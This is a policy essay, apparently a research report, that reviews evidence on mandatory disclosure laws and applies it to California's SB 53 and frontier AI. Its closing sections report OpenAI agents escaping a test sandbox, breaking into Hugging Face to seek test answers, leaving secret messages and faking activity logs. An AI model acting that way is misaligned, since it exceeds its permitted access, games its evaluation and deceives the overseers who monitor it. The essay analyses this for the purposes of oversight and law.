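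*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie 2003) compared restaurants before and after the change, using the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998 and quarterly sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which helped separate the effect of the cards from that of other events. The results fit the theory. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the change, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B.

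But scores might have risen only because inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital records. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illnesses fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses in Los Angeles rose by 2.9 percent. From these comparisons, they estimated that mandatory cards cut food-related admissions by about 20 percent. They also calculated that diners switching from dirty restaurants to clean ones could not account for the whole drop, so some kitchens must have become cleaner.

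*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and that people cited the illness result in 61 percent of the debates the researchers identified. When the researchers extended the hospital data from five years to 26, the result no longer held. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the county began grading, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. The original method produced nearly the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. It also assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the rest of the state. When the researchers dropped that assumption, the effect of the cards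 disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*. They reported a pronounced fall in foodborne illness in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether one county's grade cards could have immediately cut illness by a fifth across the whole region. Such a large and immediate effect on other counties does seem unlikely.

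Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably responded to the cards. The health benefit is much less certain. Without the hospital data, it is also harder to rule out that inspectors simply gave higher marks. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that after the city introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. But that study also compares a city with the rest of its state, so a regional difference such as an outbreak could distort its result in the same way.

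### Drinking-water reports

Water customers are also the people at risk, but they can't easily switch suppliers. Under 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act, community water suppliers must give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers that serve at least 10,000 people must mail it. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Among the larger suppliers, mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

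Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to more than 46,000 suppliers across the country. They matched similar suppliers that faced different disclosure requirements because of their size, and compared how violations changed after the requirements began. Health violations fell by about a third, and the reduction lasted for at least four years. Requiring suppliers to produce a report seemed to matter more than how the report reached customers. Suppliers can kill more microbes by adding disinfectant, but this creates by-products that may cause cancer. They found no evidence that suppliers had reduced one risk by increasing the other.

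Customers' purchases can hardly explain these results. Nearly all the suppliers are local monopolies, and about half are public bodies. Households can buy bottled water, but the researchers roughly estimate that drinking accounts for only about 3 percent of the water a household uses. Bennear and Olmstead first favoured a political explanation. In a later commentary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, they wrote that suppliers may have feared a public reaction. They doubted that suppliers learned much from compiling the reports, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state.

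In the national study, the reductions did not vary with customers' income or party politics, which the two of them and Baker took as a sign that public pressure was not the main cause. They now thought it more likely that measuring and reporting had led suppliers to improve their own processes, though they had no data on those processes.

The violation records also have gaps. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations to the federal Environmental Protection Agency. *Sampling Out* (Bennear and colleagues, 2009) found that some Massachusetts suppliers took extra samples to avoid recording a violation of the main rule on bacteria. If suppliers did more of this once customers could read about their violations, some of the recorded improvement did not reflect cleaner water.

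The water studies are good evidence that disclosure can change a supplier's conduct when customers have nowhere else to go, but not that customers' choices cause the change. The water reports disclosed violations of legal limits on contaminants, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no such limits for AI models. The reports also went to the people who drank the water, whereas most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm receive nothing from the developer. Laws on factory pollution and mine safety are a closer comparison because they also concern people other than the buyer.

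### Customers who bear more, or care more

The customers in the invented example bear 2 percent of the harm, but some real customers would bear far more. A bank that connects an AI model to its systems could lose money and data if an attacker hijacks the model. A retailer that relies on a model to answer customers loses sales when the model fails. Customers might bear most of the loss in such accidents. If they bore 60 percent of the $100 billion, they would pay up to $60 million a year for the safeguard, and the developer would install it. In an attack with a biological weapon, customers would be hardly more likely to suffer than anyone else, and switching suppliers would not protect them. Informed customers could therefore give developers a strong reason to prevent hijacking but very little reason to guard against biological weapons.

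Some precautions would protect both customers and outsiders. Security that protects a bank's data may also make the model harder to steal, which would benefit outsiders at no cost to them. But the state laws do little to help businesses push for such precautions. The published documents deal with catastrophic risks, while a firm deciding which model to trust with its accounts also wants to know about ordinary failures and past incidents. A large customer can demand that information in its contract, but it doesn't need SB 53 to do so.

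Some sellers indemnify their customers, meaning they promise to compensate them for certain losses. A developer that does this has its own reason to prevent those losses. But an indemnity protects the customer, and it helps other people only if liability law lets them sue the customer successfully.

Buyers may also care about people they have never met. Some shoppers, for example, already pay extra for fair-trade coffee. To make up the missing $38 million, customers would have to give a dollar of harm to a stranger as much weight as about 39 cents of harm to themselves. Purchasing departments seem unlikely to do that. But the $38 million is only $3.80 a year for each of 10 million individual subscribers, and many people would probably pay that if they thought it would work.

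But one subscriber's $3.80 doesn't change whether the developer installs a safeguard, because that depends on whether enough other subscribers pay. By contrast, each bag of coffee a shopper buys may help a grower a little. Altruistic buyers of AI would need some way to act together, such as through a large employer or a government department that buys on behalf of thousands of people.

### Investors and staff

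Shareholders would not bear the strangers' losses either, but they could still lose a lot of money. In Milgrom's model of a securities market, good news raises a share's price because investors expect a higher return. By that logic, news of a danger to outsiders should matter to investors to the extent that it could cost the company money. After a $100 billion accident, a developer might lose its customers and face lawsuits or a ban. If the accident would cut the company's value by $38 billion, the hypothetical safeguard is worth $38 million a year to shareholders. Together with the customers' $2 million, that just covers the safeguard's cost.

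A developer worth several hundred billion dollars could lose $38 billion in this way, so self-interest may well give it reason to install the safeguard. A developer worth $5 billion cannot lose more than that, and its shareholders would value the safeguard at no more than $5 million a year. Fear of ruin is therefore a weaker incentive for smaller developers, whose models might be just as dangerous.

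This is a serious reason to expect large developers to take some care, but it is a weaker argument for disclosure. Managers who know about the danger have this incentive whether or not they publish anything. Disclosure strengthens it only if investors learn about a danger that managers had ignored or kept from them. Investors may also react the wrong way. The share price might fall if a document revealed that extra safety tests would delay a profitable model.

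Employees may be better placed than customers to insist on safeguards, because they are fewer and hard to replace. Economists considered employees early on, and Dranove and Jin trace the term "unraveling" to a 1978 paper that used an example from the labour market. If the developer in the invented example has 2,000 employees, the missing $38 million comes to $19,000 each. The safeguard would pay for itself if they accepted that much less a year to work for a company that had it. Researchers with offers from several companies might negotiate such a deal. But people who work on a model already know more about it than its published report contains, so disclosure probably matters more to recruits and to staff in other departments.

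Departures could also make matters worse. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain worry less, and the developer may go on building the same model. The same can happen with customers. A diner who leaves a dirty restaurant escapes the danger, so illness falls even if the kitchen stays dirty. But when cautious customers leave a careless AI developer, other people gain much less, particularly if the danger comes from something the developer does internally before it sells anything.

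SB 53 is still new, and there appears to be no study yet of how AI customers, investors or staff respond to disclosure, as Jin and Leslie studied diners. Such a study would be hard to carry out. Los Angeles County graded every restaurant on the same scale, and its cities adopted the rule at different times. There are few frontier developers, and each writes its framework in its own terms. They post their documents online, so customers in states without a disclosure law can read them too and can't serve as a comparison group.

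Developers also tend to publish a model's transparency report when they release the model. If sales then rise, the most likely cause is the model's capabilities, and it would be very difficult to detect the customers who stayed away because of its risks. Researchers might learn more from news between releases. If a large developer announced that it was weakening a safeguard in its framework, a researcher could compare its subsequent sales and resignations with those of its rivals.

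## What happened when other laws made firms disclose harm to outsiders?

Since the 1980s, US lawmakers have made companies publish figures on toxic chemicals, mine safety, greenhouse gases and fracking, and economists have measured how the companies responded. In several of the more careful studies, the harm fell by about a tenth. Customers seem to have had little to do with the drop, but a firm's neighbours, workers, investors and rivals may react to news that its customers would ignore.

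Those harms happened often enough for researchers to count, but an AI catastrophe would be more like a disastrous explosion at a chemical plant, which is rare. Since 1999, chemical plants have had to describe their worst possible accident to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). There is far less evidence on whether publishing these descriptions prevents accidents, partly because Congress quickly restricted who could read them.

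### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Two years later, Congress passed a law to tell Americans about the chemicals in their own neighbourhoods. It created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic chemicals that factories release each year. Manufacturers that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report their releases, but the law did not limit those releases or fine anyone for them. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* recounts that companies only had to file a simple annual statement, and that the world regarded the inventory as an immediate success.

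Releases reported to the Toxics Release Inventory fell by 46 percent from 1988 to 1999 while the economy grew rapidly, according to Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?* By 1997, EPA was calling the inventory one of the most effective environmental requirements ever.

Investors reacted the day EPA released the first figures, in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the companies in the database lost an average of $4.1 million in value that day, compared with what the general movement of the market would have predicted. Journalists were also more likely to write about a company if its figures were high. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen furthest later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

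The losses in share value probably reflect what investors expected the pollution to cost the companies in clean-ups, lawsuits and tighter rules. It is less certain that the fall in share prices caused the later cuts. The companies that surprised investors most may also have had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate, and might have eliminated it anyway. Investors' reactions also varied by industry. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* reports that investors rewarded electric utilities for cutting emissions but did not punish them for increases. Chemical companies were punished for increases and not rewarded for cuts.

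Bui observed in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the existing research consisted mainly of stock-market studies like these. Such studies can show that investors noticed the figures, but not how much of the 46 percent fall was due to disclosure. That question may never have a good answer. Nobody kept a national record of these releases before the inventory began, so researchers have no earlier trend to extend. Large manufacturers across the country joined at the same time, so there is no similar group of plants that did not have to report. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have cut some releases even without disclosure.

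Some of the fall may not have happened, because companies report their own releases and often estimate them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, compared the reports with readings from EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies had reported. The paper also examined the first digits of the companies' figures. In many sets of measurements, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some plants were reporting inaccurately.

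Local people also paid attention to the inventory, at least when they lived very near a plant. Sanders found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution when EPA added new information to the inventory, although earlier researchers had found that households ignored the data. House prices fell only within about half a mile of the largest emitters. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their toxic emissions and released less.

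The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by much less than 46 percent, and nobody can say by how much. Later researchers had the advantage of studying laws that applied to only some firms or began at different times.

### Mine owners and their investors

Miners are not the mine's customers, but unlike a factory's neighbours they have a contract with the owner and can leave, so they fall somewhere between the diners of Los Angeles and the potential victims of an AI catastrophe. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees companies that sell shares to the public, to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public, so the requirement only put them in front of people who read financial reports.

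Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to include safety records in financial reports. According to Woody's summary of the results for the 151 registered owners, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Counting citations per hour matters because inspectors might find fewer faults simply by visiting less often. Productivity also fell, so the improvement had a cost, and the owners probably changed more than their record-keeping.

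Investors seem to have driven the change. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that a company's value fell by 0.39 percent on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which requires the owner to get miners out of a dangerous area at once. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $39 million, far more than the fine for most safety violations. In another abstract, Christensen and colleagues report that including the records in financial statements appeared to make investors more aware of safety problems, even though they were already public.

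Disclosure may not explain all of the improvement. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner was listed on the stock exchange, and other listed owners may have improved their mines partly because the disaster frightened them. Still, the study is good evidence that it matters who receives a disclosure and where they find it. An investor who wanted to read a frontier AI framework would have to look for it on the developer's website.

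### Workers and bad publicity

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety rules, publicizes violations itself. In 2009, it began issuing a press release whenever an employer's penalty was at least $40,000, and it sent these releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) uses this cutoff as a natural experiment. Whether a penalty falls just above or just below $40,000 is largely a matter of luck, so employers on either side should otherwise be similar.

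Johnson found that publicity about one offending workplace led others to comply better with the rules, and fewer of their workers were injured. Talking Biz News reports that compliance improved by 73 percent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of a single press release. This effect is much larger than those in the other studies, but it applies to workplaces near the offending employer and in the same industry, not to the whole country.

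Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Workers who read about a dangerous factory nearby may begin to question the safety of their own. The effect may be weaker today, since the American Economic Association points out in its account of the study that unions have lost power and many local newspapers are struggling.

Each press release named an employer and the rules it had broken. Other employers had to follow the same rules, so they could easily tell whether they risked similar publicity. The threat was also credible because OSHA could inspect any of them.

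### Rivals and the fear of future laws

Greenhouse gases are a harder case for disclosure. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a plant releases it, so nearly all of the damage falls on people who live far away and have never heard of the plant. EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires thousands of industrial facilities to measure and report their emissions. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the data became public.

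According to SMU Cox, his business school, Tomar found that managers were using the data to compare their own emissions with those of similar facilities and trying to match the better performers. He had expected to find that investors, environmental groups and regulators were putting pressure on the facilities. Concern about future legislation seems to have motivated the managers. A plant that emits more than its rivals would pay more under a carbon tax and would be an obvious target for a new rule.

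Tomar also tried to separate the effect of publishing emissions from that of measuring them, and measurement alone did not seem to reduce them. In the drinking-water case, by contrast, the researchers came to suspect that suppliers had improved because they had to measure and report. A water supplier that finds a fault can fix it without knowing how its neighbours are doing, but a cement plant's managers may need to see other plants' figures to realise that their own emissions are unusually high.

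Pressure from investors could also lead firms to reduce emissions. Tomar accepted that the SEC's proposed climate disclosure rule might work in ways other than the one he had found, such as through closer scrutiny by investors. *Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures* cites an estimate that investors value a company $212 lower for each additional metric ton of carbon it discloses. It also lists several studies in which firms reduced their emissions after governments required them to disclose.

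### Fracking and its neighbours

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals underground to crack rock and release oil or gas. The water that comes back up is often extremely salty and can reach streams if the company spills or mishandles it. As fracking spread, many states began requiring companies to disclose details of their wells, including the chemicals they used. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023) studied how these rules affected rivers and streams by tracking concentrations of the salts that fracking leaves behind.

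They estimated that the disclosure rules reduced fracking's impact on surface water by 9 to 17 percent. A later summary by Bonetti and colleagues, published in May 2025, gives 9 to 14 percent. Companies did not drill many fewer wells, and most of the improvement came from less pollution per well. The researchers also found that companies spilled wastewater less often.

This is probably the best evidence that a disclosure law can protect outsiders. The salt readings came from water samples, not the companies' own reports, so the companies could not have produced the improvement by changing how they reported. Customers could not have caused it either, because drivers can't tell which well their fuel came from. Bonetti and colleagues attribute the improvement to public pressure. It was largest where local media were strong and people were active in civic groups and protests.

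The rules let a resident worried about her stream find out which company had drilled the well uphill and what it had pumped into the ground. She could then take that information to a newspaper or a public meeting.

### Who needs to read a disclosure?

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of mandatory disclosure. Their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) argues that it fails repeatedly, mainly because lawmakers expect too much of the people who receive it. Borrowers don't read the mortgage documents they sign, and patients don't remember the risks listed on consent forms. Many people can't understand the documents even when they try. People also receive too many disclosures to attend to them all, though each may seem reasonable by itself. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms would help much, because the decisions themselves are complicated.

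Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic. Their book *Full Disclosure* (2007) compares disclosure policies that worked with others that did not. They argue that information has to reach people when they are making a decision, in a form they can use. Those decisions have to matter to the firm, which must notice the reaction and be able to respond by reducing the harm. A grade in a restaurant window meets all these conditions, but a binder of chemical data sheets in a factory office meets few of them, since a worker would have to find the right sheet, understand it and have some way to act on it.

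These books conflict less than they seem to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about individuals making unfamiliar personal decisions, and they are probably right that few customers would read a long document about the risks of an AI model. But the laws on mines, emissions and fracking did not depend on many ordinary people reading the disclosures. Investors already read financial reports, and plant managers already followed their competitors. Residents of a fracking county could rely on a local reporter or campaigner to look up the wells.

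Firms in these cases could also show that they had improved. A mine owner who spends money on safety can show investors that citations have fallen, and a power company can show lower emissions. A company that makes a disaster less likely has nothing comparable to show, because in most years the disaster would not have happened anyway. Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions are therefore much harder to meet for the gravest risks.

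### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required EPA to write rules for preventing accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. EPA's 1996 rule created the Risk Management Program, which covers facilities that keep more than a threshold quantity of listed toxic or flammable substances. Each facility must file a plan with EPA that covers its accident history, its prevention and emergency programmes, and the effects a worst-case release would have outside the site. A water treatment works that stores enough chlorine must estimate how far a poisonous cloud could travel and how many people live in its path.

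These scenarios are the closest counterpart in older law to the catastrophic-risk assessments that large AI developers must now summarize. They describe rare events that would mostly harm outsiders, and the company knows much more about the danger than anyone else.

EPA had intended to post the plans online when the first ones arrived in 1999. Security officials and the chemical industry objected that a national, searchable list of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets. That August, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted access to the worst-case analyses. The public can still read them on paper in federal reading rooms. A visitor can ask about up to 10 facilities a year anywhere in the country, as well as any facility whose danger zone reaches the emergency planning district where she lives or works. EPA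 admits in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that even large states have few reading rooms and that these are generally not close to the communities at risk.

Congress also ordered one assessment of the terrorism risk from posting the scenarios and another of the incentives publication would give companies to reduce accidents. The Justice Department completed the terrorism assessment in April 2000 and found that gathering scattered public facts in one place would itself help criminals identify targets. EPA carried out the incentives assessment the same year, but Congress left the restrictions in place.

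The argument has since continued over the parts of the plans that the 1999 Act does not restrict. In 2017, EPA required facilities to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days, and to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident. Its regulatory impact analysis cited two studies indicating that information about local chemicals made nearby property markets more efficient and helped communities direct resources to emergency preparation. Both are benefits, but neither is a reduction in accidents. A lower price for a house near a refinery, for example, compensates the buyer for the danger but does not reduce it.

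EPA withdrew the information duty in 2019 because it now thought the 2017 rule had "underweighted security concerns", but it kept the public meetings. In 2024 it restored the duty, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a facility. It chose six miles because 90 percent of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals fall within that range. EPA cited research that had found no terrorist attack on the process industries in North America since the 1970s, apart from transport and pipelines. It also cited a review suggesting that informed communities were better prepared.

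EPA's latest proposal, published on February 24, 2026, would remove the duty again. EPA would instead use its own online tool to publish a standard set of facts about each facility, including the facility's chemicals, accident history and emergency contacts. To protect the facilities, the tool would no longer have a map, and people could search only by county or facility name. EPA estimates that ending the information duty would save facilities $12.7 million a year, out of total savings from the proposal of about $235 million to $242 million. EPA also says it knows of no new data linking public access to sensitive plan information with more crime or intentional releases.

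EPA has therefore gone back and forth between emphasizing that disclosure could prevent accidents and that it could help terrorists. It has never measured either effect well and has little evidence for either. In its 2026 document, EPA still accepts that people who know about local hazards can prepare for them better, and it cites the Toxics Release Inventory to show that facility data can be public without increasing security risks.

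Opponents filed comments on May 11, 2026, the extended deadline. Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, objected on behalf of the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of academics and non-profit staff. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026) came from a coalition of health and community groups. In August, law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal, and the federal regulatory agenda's *View Rule* page lists it at the "Proposed Rule Stage". This is the fourth proposed revision in ten years, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026).

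Because of these changes, researchers can't compare accidents before and after a duty to answer the public's requests for information. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains that facilities had until 2021 or 2022 to comply with the main parts of the 2017 rule, and EPA rescinded many of them before then. The 2024 rule's duty to answer requests does not begin until May 10, 2027. Facilities have therefore never had to answer them under either rule.

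Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. EPA cites this as a sign that the programme worked well enough before the 2024 changes. The information duty can't have caused the fall, since it was not yet in force. But the fall doesn't show that the duty would have been useless, especially against the very large accidents that make up a small part of the total.

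The effect of disclosure on rare disasters would be hard to measure even under a stable rule. If a group of plants had a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and disclosure cut that chance by a third, the chance of seeing no disaster in 20 years would rise from about 82 percent to about 87 percent. A country with the rule and a country without it would most likely both go 20 years without a disaster. Christensen and colleagues could detect an 11 percent change in mine citations only because inspectors write so many of them.

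### What carries over to frontier AI

The same statistical problem applies to AI catastrophes, even if SB 53 and the RAISE Act work well. Researchers would have to study something more frequent that tends to come before a catastrophe, as safety citations can come before a mine disaster. Critical safety incidents are the obvious candidate, but the public will see only anonymised totals. Christensen and colleagues could not have done their study with only one annual figure for all mines.

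Local pressure, which seems to have worked well on fracking companies, probably carries over least to AI. Bonetti and colleagues found the largest improvements where people lived near the wells and had newspapers that reported on them. An AI catastrophe could harm people anywhere, so no town has a special reason to organise. National campaign groups and technology reporters may apply some of the same pressure, but they can't point to a contaminated stream, and they have to persuade readers to care about an event that has not happened.

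Comparison between rivals looks more promising. Few companies develop frontier models, their staff can read each other's published documents, and lawmakers in several states have already proposed stricter rules. Tomar found that facilities responded to a similar combination of visible rivals and likely legislation, even though the victims of climate change were scattered around the world. If one developer published a better way to test whether models help people make biological weapons, others might copy it to avoid having to explain to legislators why they hadn't.

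But the facilities in Tomar's study all reported emissions in tonnes, so a manager could see that a similar plant emitted 20 percent less. AI frameworks have no common unit, which makes it very hard to say that one developer is 20 percent safer than another. A state could ask for a few standard measures, such as results from the same tests on every new model. Some developers might be tempted to report their results too favorably, and De Marchi and Hamilton's work on toxic releases suggests that officials should check a sample themselves.

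Investors could respond to AI disclosures as they did to mine safety records, but only if the disclosures reported specific events. In the mine study, investors reacted to an order about a particular mine on a particular day. A framework that a developer updates once a year contains little such news.

Publicity about penalties might also influence other AI developers, as it influenced other employers in Johnson's study. A state lawsuit against a large developer for breaking its own framework would publicly name the company. But OSHA enforces the same rules on every employer, so a press release about one missing guardrail gave every nearby factory a reason to check its own. AI developers write their own commitments, so a developer that saw a rival fined for skipping a promised test might run its own tests more carefully or drop the promise.

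## What has California's law brought to light so far?

By late November 2026, almost eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California did not appear to have sought a penalty under it. One watchdog group had used documents made public under the law to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The law's incident-reporting rules had brought nothing to public notice. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a test and broke into another company's computers, and the public later learned of breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's systems. News of these events came from a victim, the developers and journalists. State officials said SB 53 did not require a report of the July attack.

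### Who has published what?

Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers have complied with SB 53. California keeps no public list of the developers the law covers, and they post their frameworks on their own websites without filing them with the state. An outsider has to work out which companies have trained a model above the computing threshold and which of those have enough revenue to count as large, then search each company's site. The state's Office of Emergency Services should know more from the confidential summaries that large developers send it.

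At a hearing on August 10, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. She did not accuse any company of a breach. Pho (2026) reported her remark in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. New York plans to publish a list of developers that have filed disclosure statements, which should make checking easier there.

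The documents are mostly familiar. An online summary, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, calls the transparency reports "model cards", the usual name for the notes that accompany a new model. The main change is that developers' safety promises now have legal force. Before 2026, a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run risked bad publicity, and now a large developer also risks a fine. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

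SB 53 still lets developers weaken those commitments if they publicly explain the changes. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Some of these changes may predate SB 53, but Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the law took effect.

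California has not settled how specific a framework must be, which companies the law should cover, or how officials should sort information about incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists all three among the choices the state faces as it puts the law into practice. These are basic matters to leave open more than ten months after the law took effect.

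The report's contributors are not hostile to SB 53. One of them, Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose advice shaped the law and now works at Anthropic. Another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the report has moved to OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that legislators can use to make later policies. By that standard, the quality of the first frameworks matters less than whether officials and the public have learned things they would not have known without the law.

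### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework was at least specific enough for outsiders to accuse the company of breaching it. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

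OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It cited the safety report released with the model, where it had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

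OpenAI may have intended this exception to its commitment from the start, but outsiders had no way of knowing that. They would also find it hard to check whether the exception applied. Even on the company's reading, someone must judge how long the model can work alone, and OpenAI knows far more about that than its critics do.

Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told the magazine it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It does not appear to have announced any finding on the complaint since.

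The complaint is the clearest example so far of the public documents working as legislators hoped. The group compared what OpenAI had promised with what it reported at release, and objected within days. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the safety report and follow its own framework, so the group was accusing OpenAI of possibly breaking the law as well as a promise.

But OpenAI had also used one of its documents to narrow the apparent meaning of another. A developer must publish and justify a material change to its framework, but it could claim that an explanation in a model's safety report only clarifies the existing text. If the state accepts that argument, vague promises will be safer for developers than clear ones. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's description of its safeguards, but it doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

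### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. According to KQED, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, because they reasoned that it might store the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, Mission Local reports.

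Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's lawyers say OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The public found out fairly quickly, but only because the agents had broken into a company that noticed them and was willing to say so.

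OpenAI lost control of its models, but the incident clearly does not meet most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody has reported a death, an injury, or anything close to $1 billion in damage, and the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

It is less clear whether the agents' behavior fits the remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. They left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of an independent investigation. This looks much like deceiving the developer, although the agents may have had other reasons for some of it.

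SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception in a test designed to provoke it. KQED and Mission Local describe the exclusion more broadly, as leaving out events that happen during an evaluation. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, and KQED writes that the models "were not told to leave the building". A model that fakes its logs during a hacking test may therefore still count under the law.

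The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Stealing test answers is arguably a long way from killing more than 50 people, but one could argue that agents able to escape their developer's network and attack another company have shown that risk. The answer depends on whether officials look at what the agents did or at what the same abilities could do next time.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. No court has ruled on the office's view, and the Attorney General, who enforces the law, could disagree. But developers now have an official statement that they need not report an attack like this one.

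Even if the law had applied, its 15-day deadline would have done little to get the news out sooner. A report on an attack discovered in mid-July would have been due in late July or early August, after OpenAI's public announcement. The state could have learned much more from an earlier warning. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack. The law did not clearly require a report on that activity either, and a company can hardly report a loss of control it has not yet recognised.

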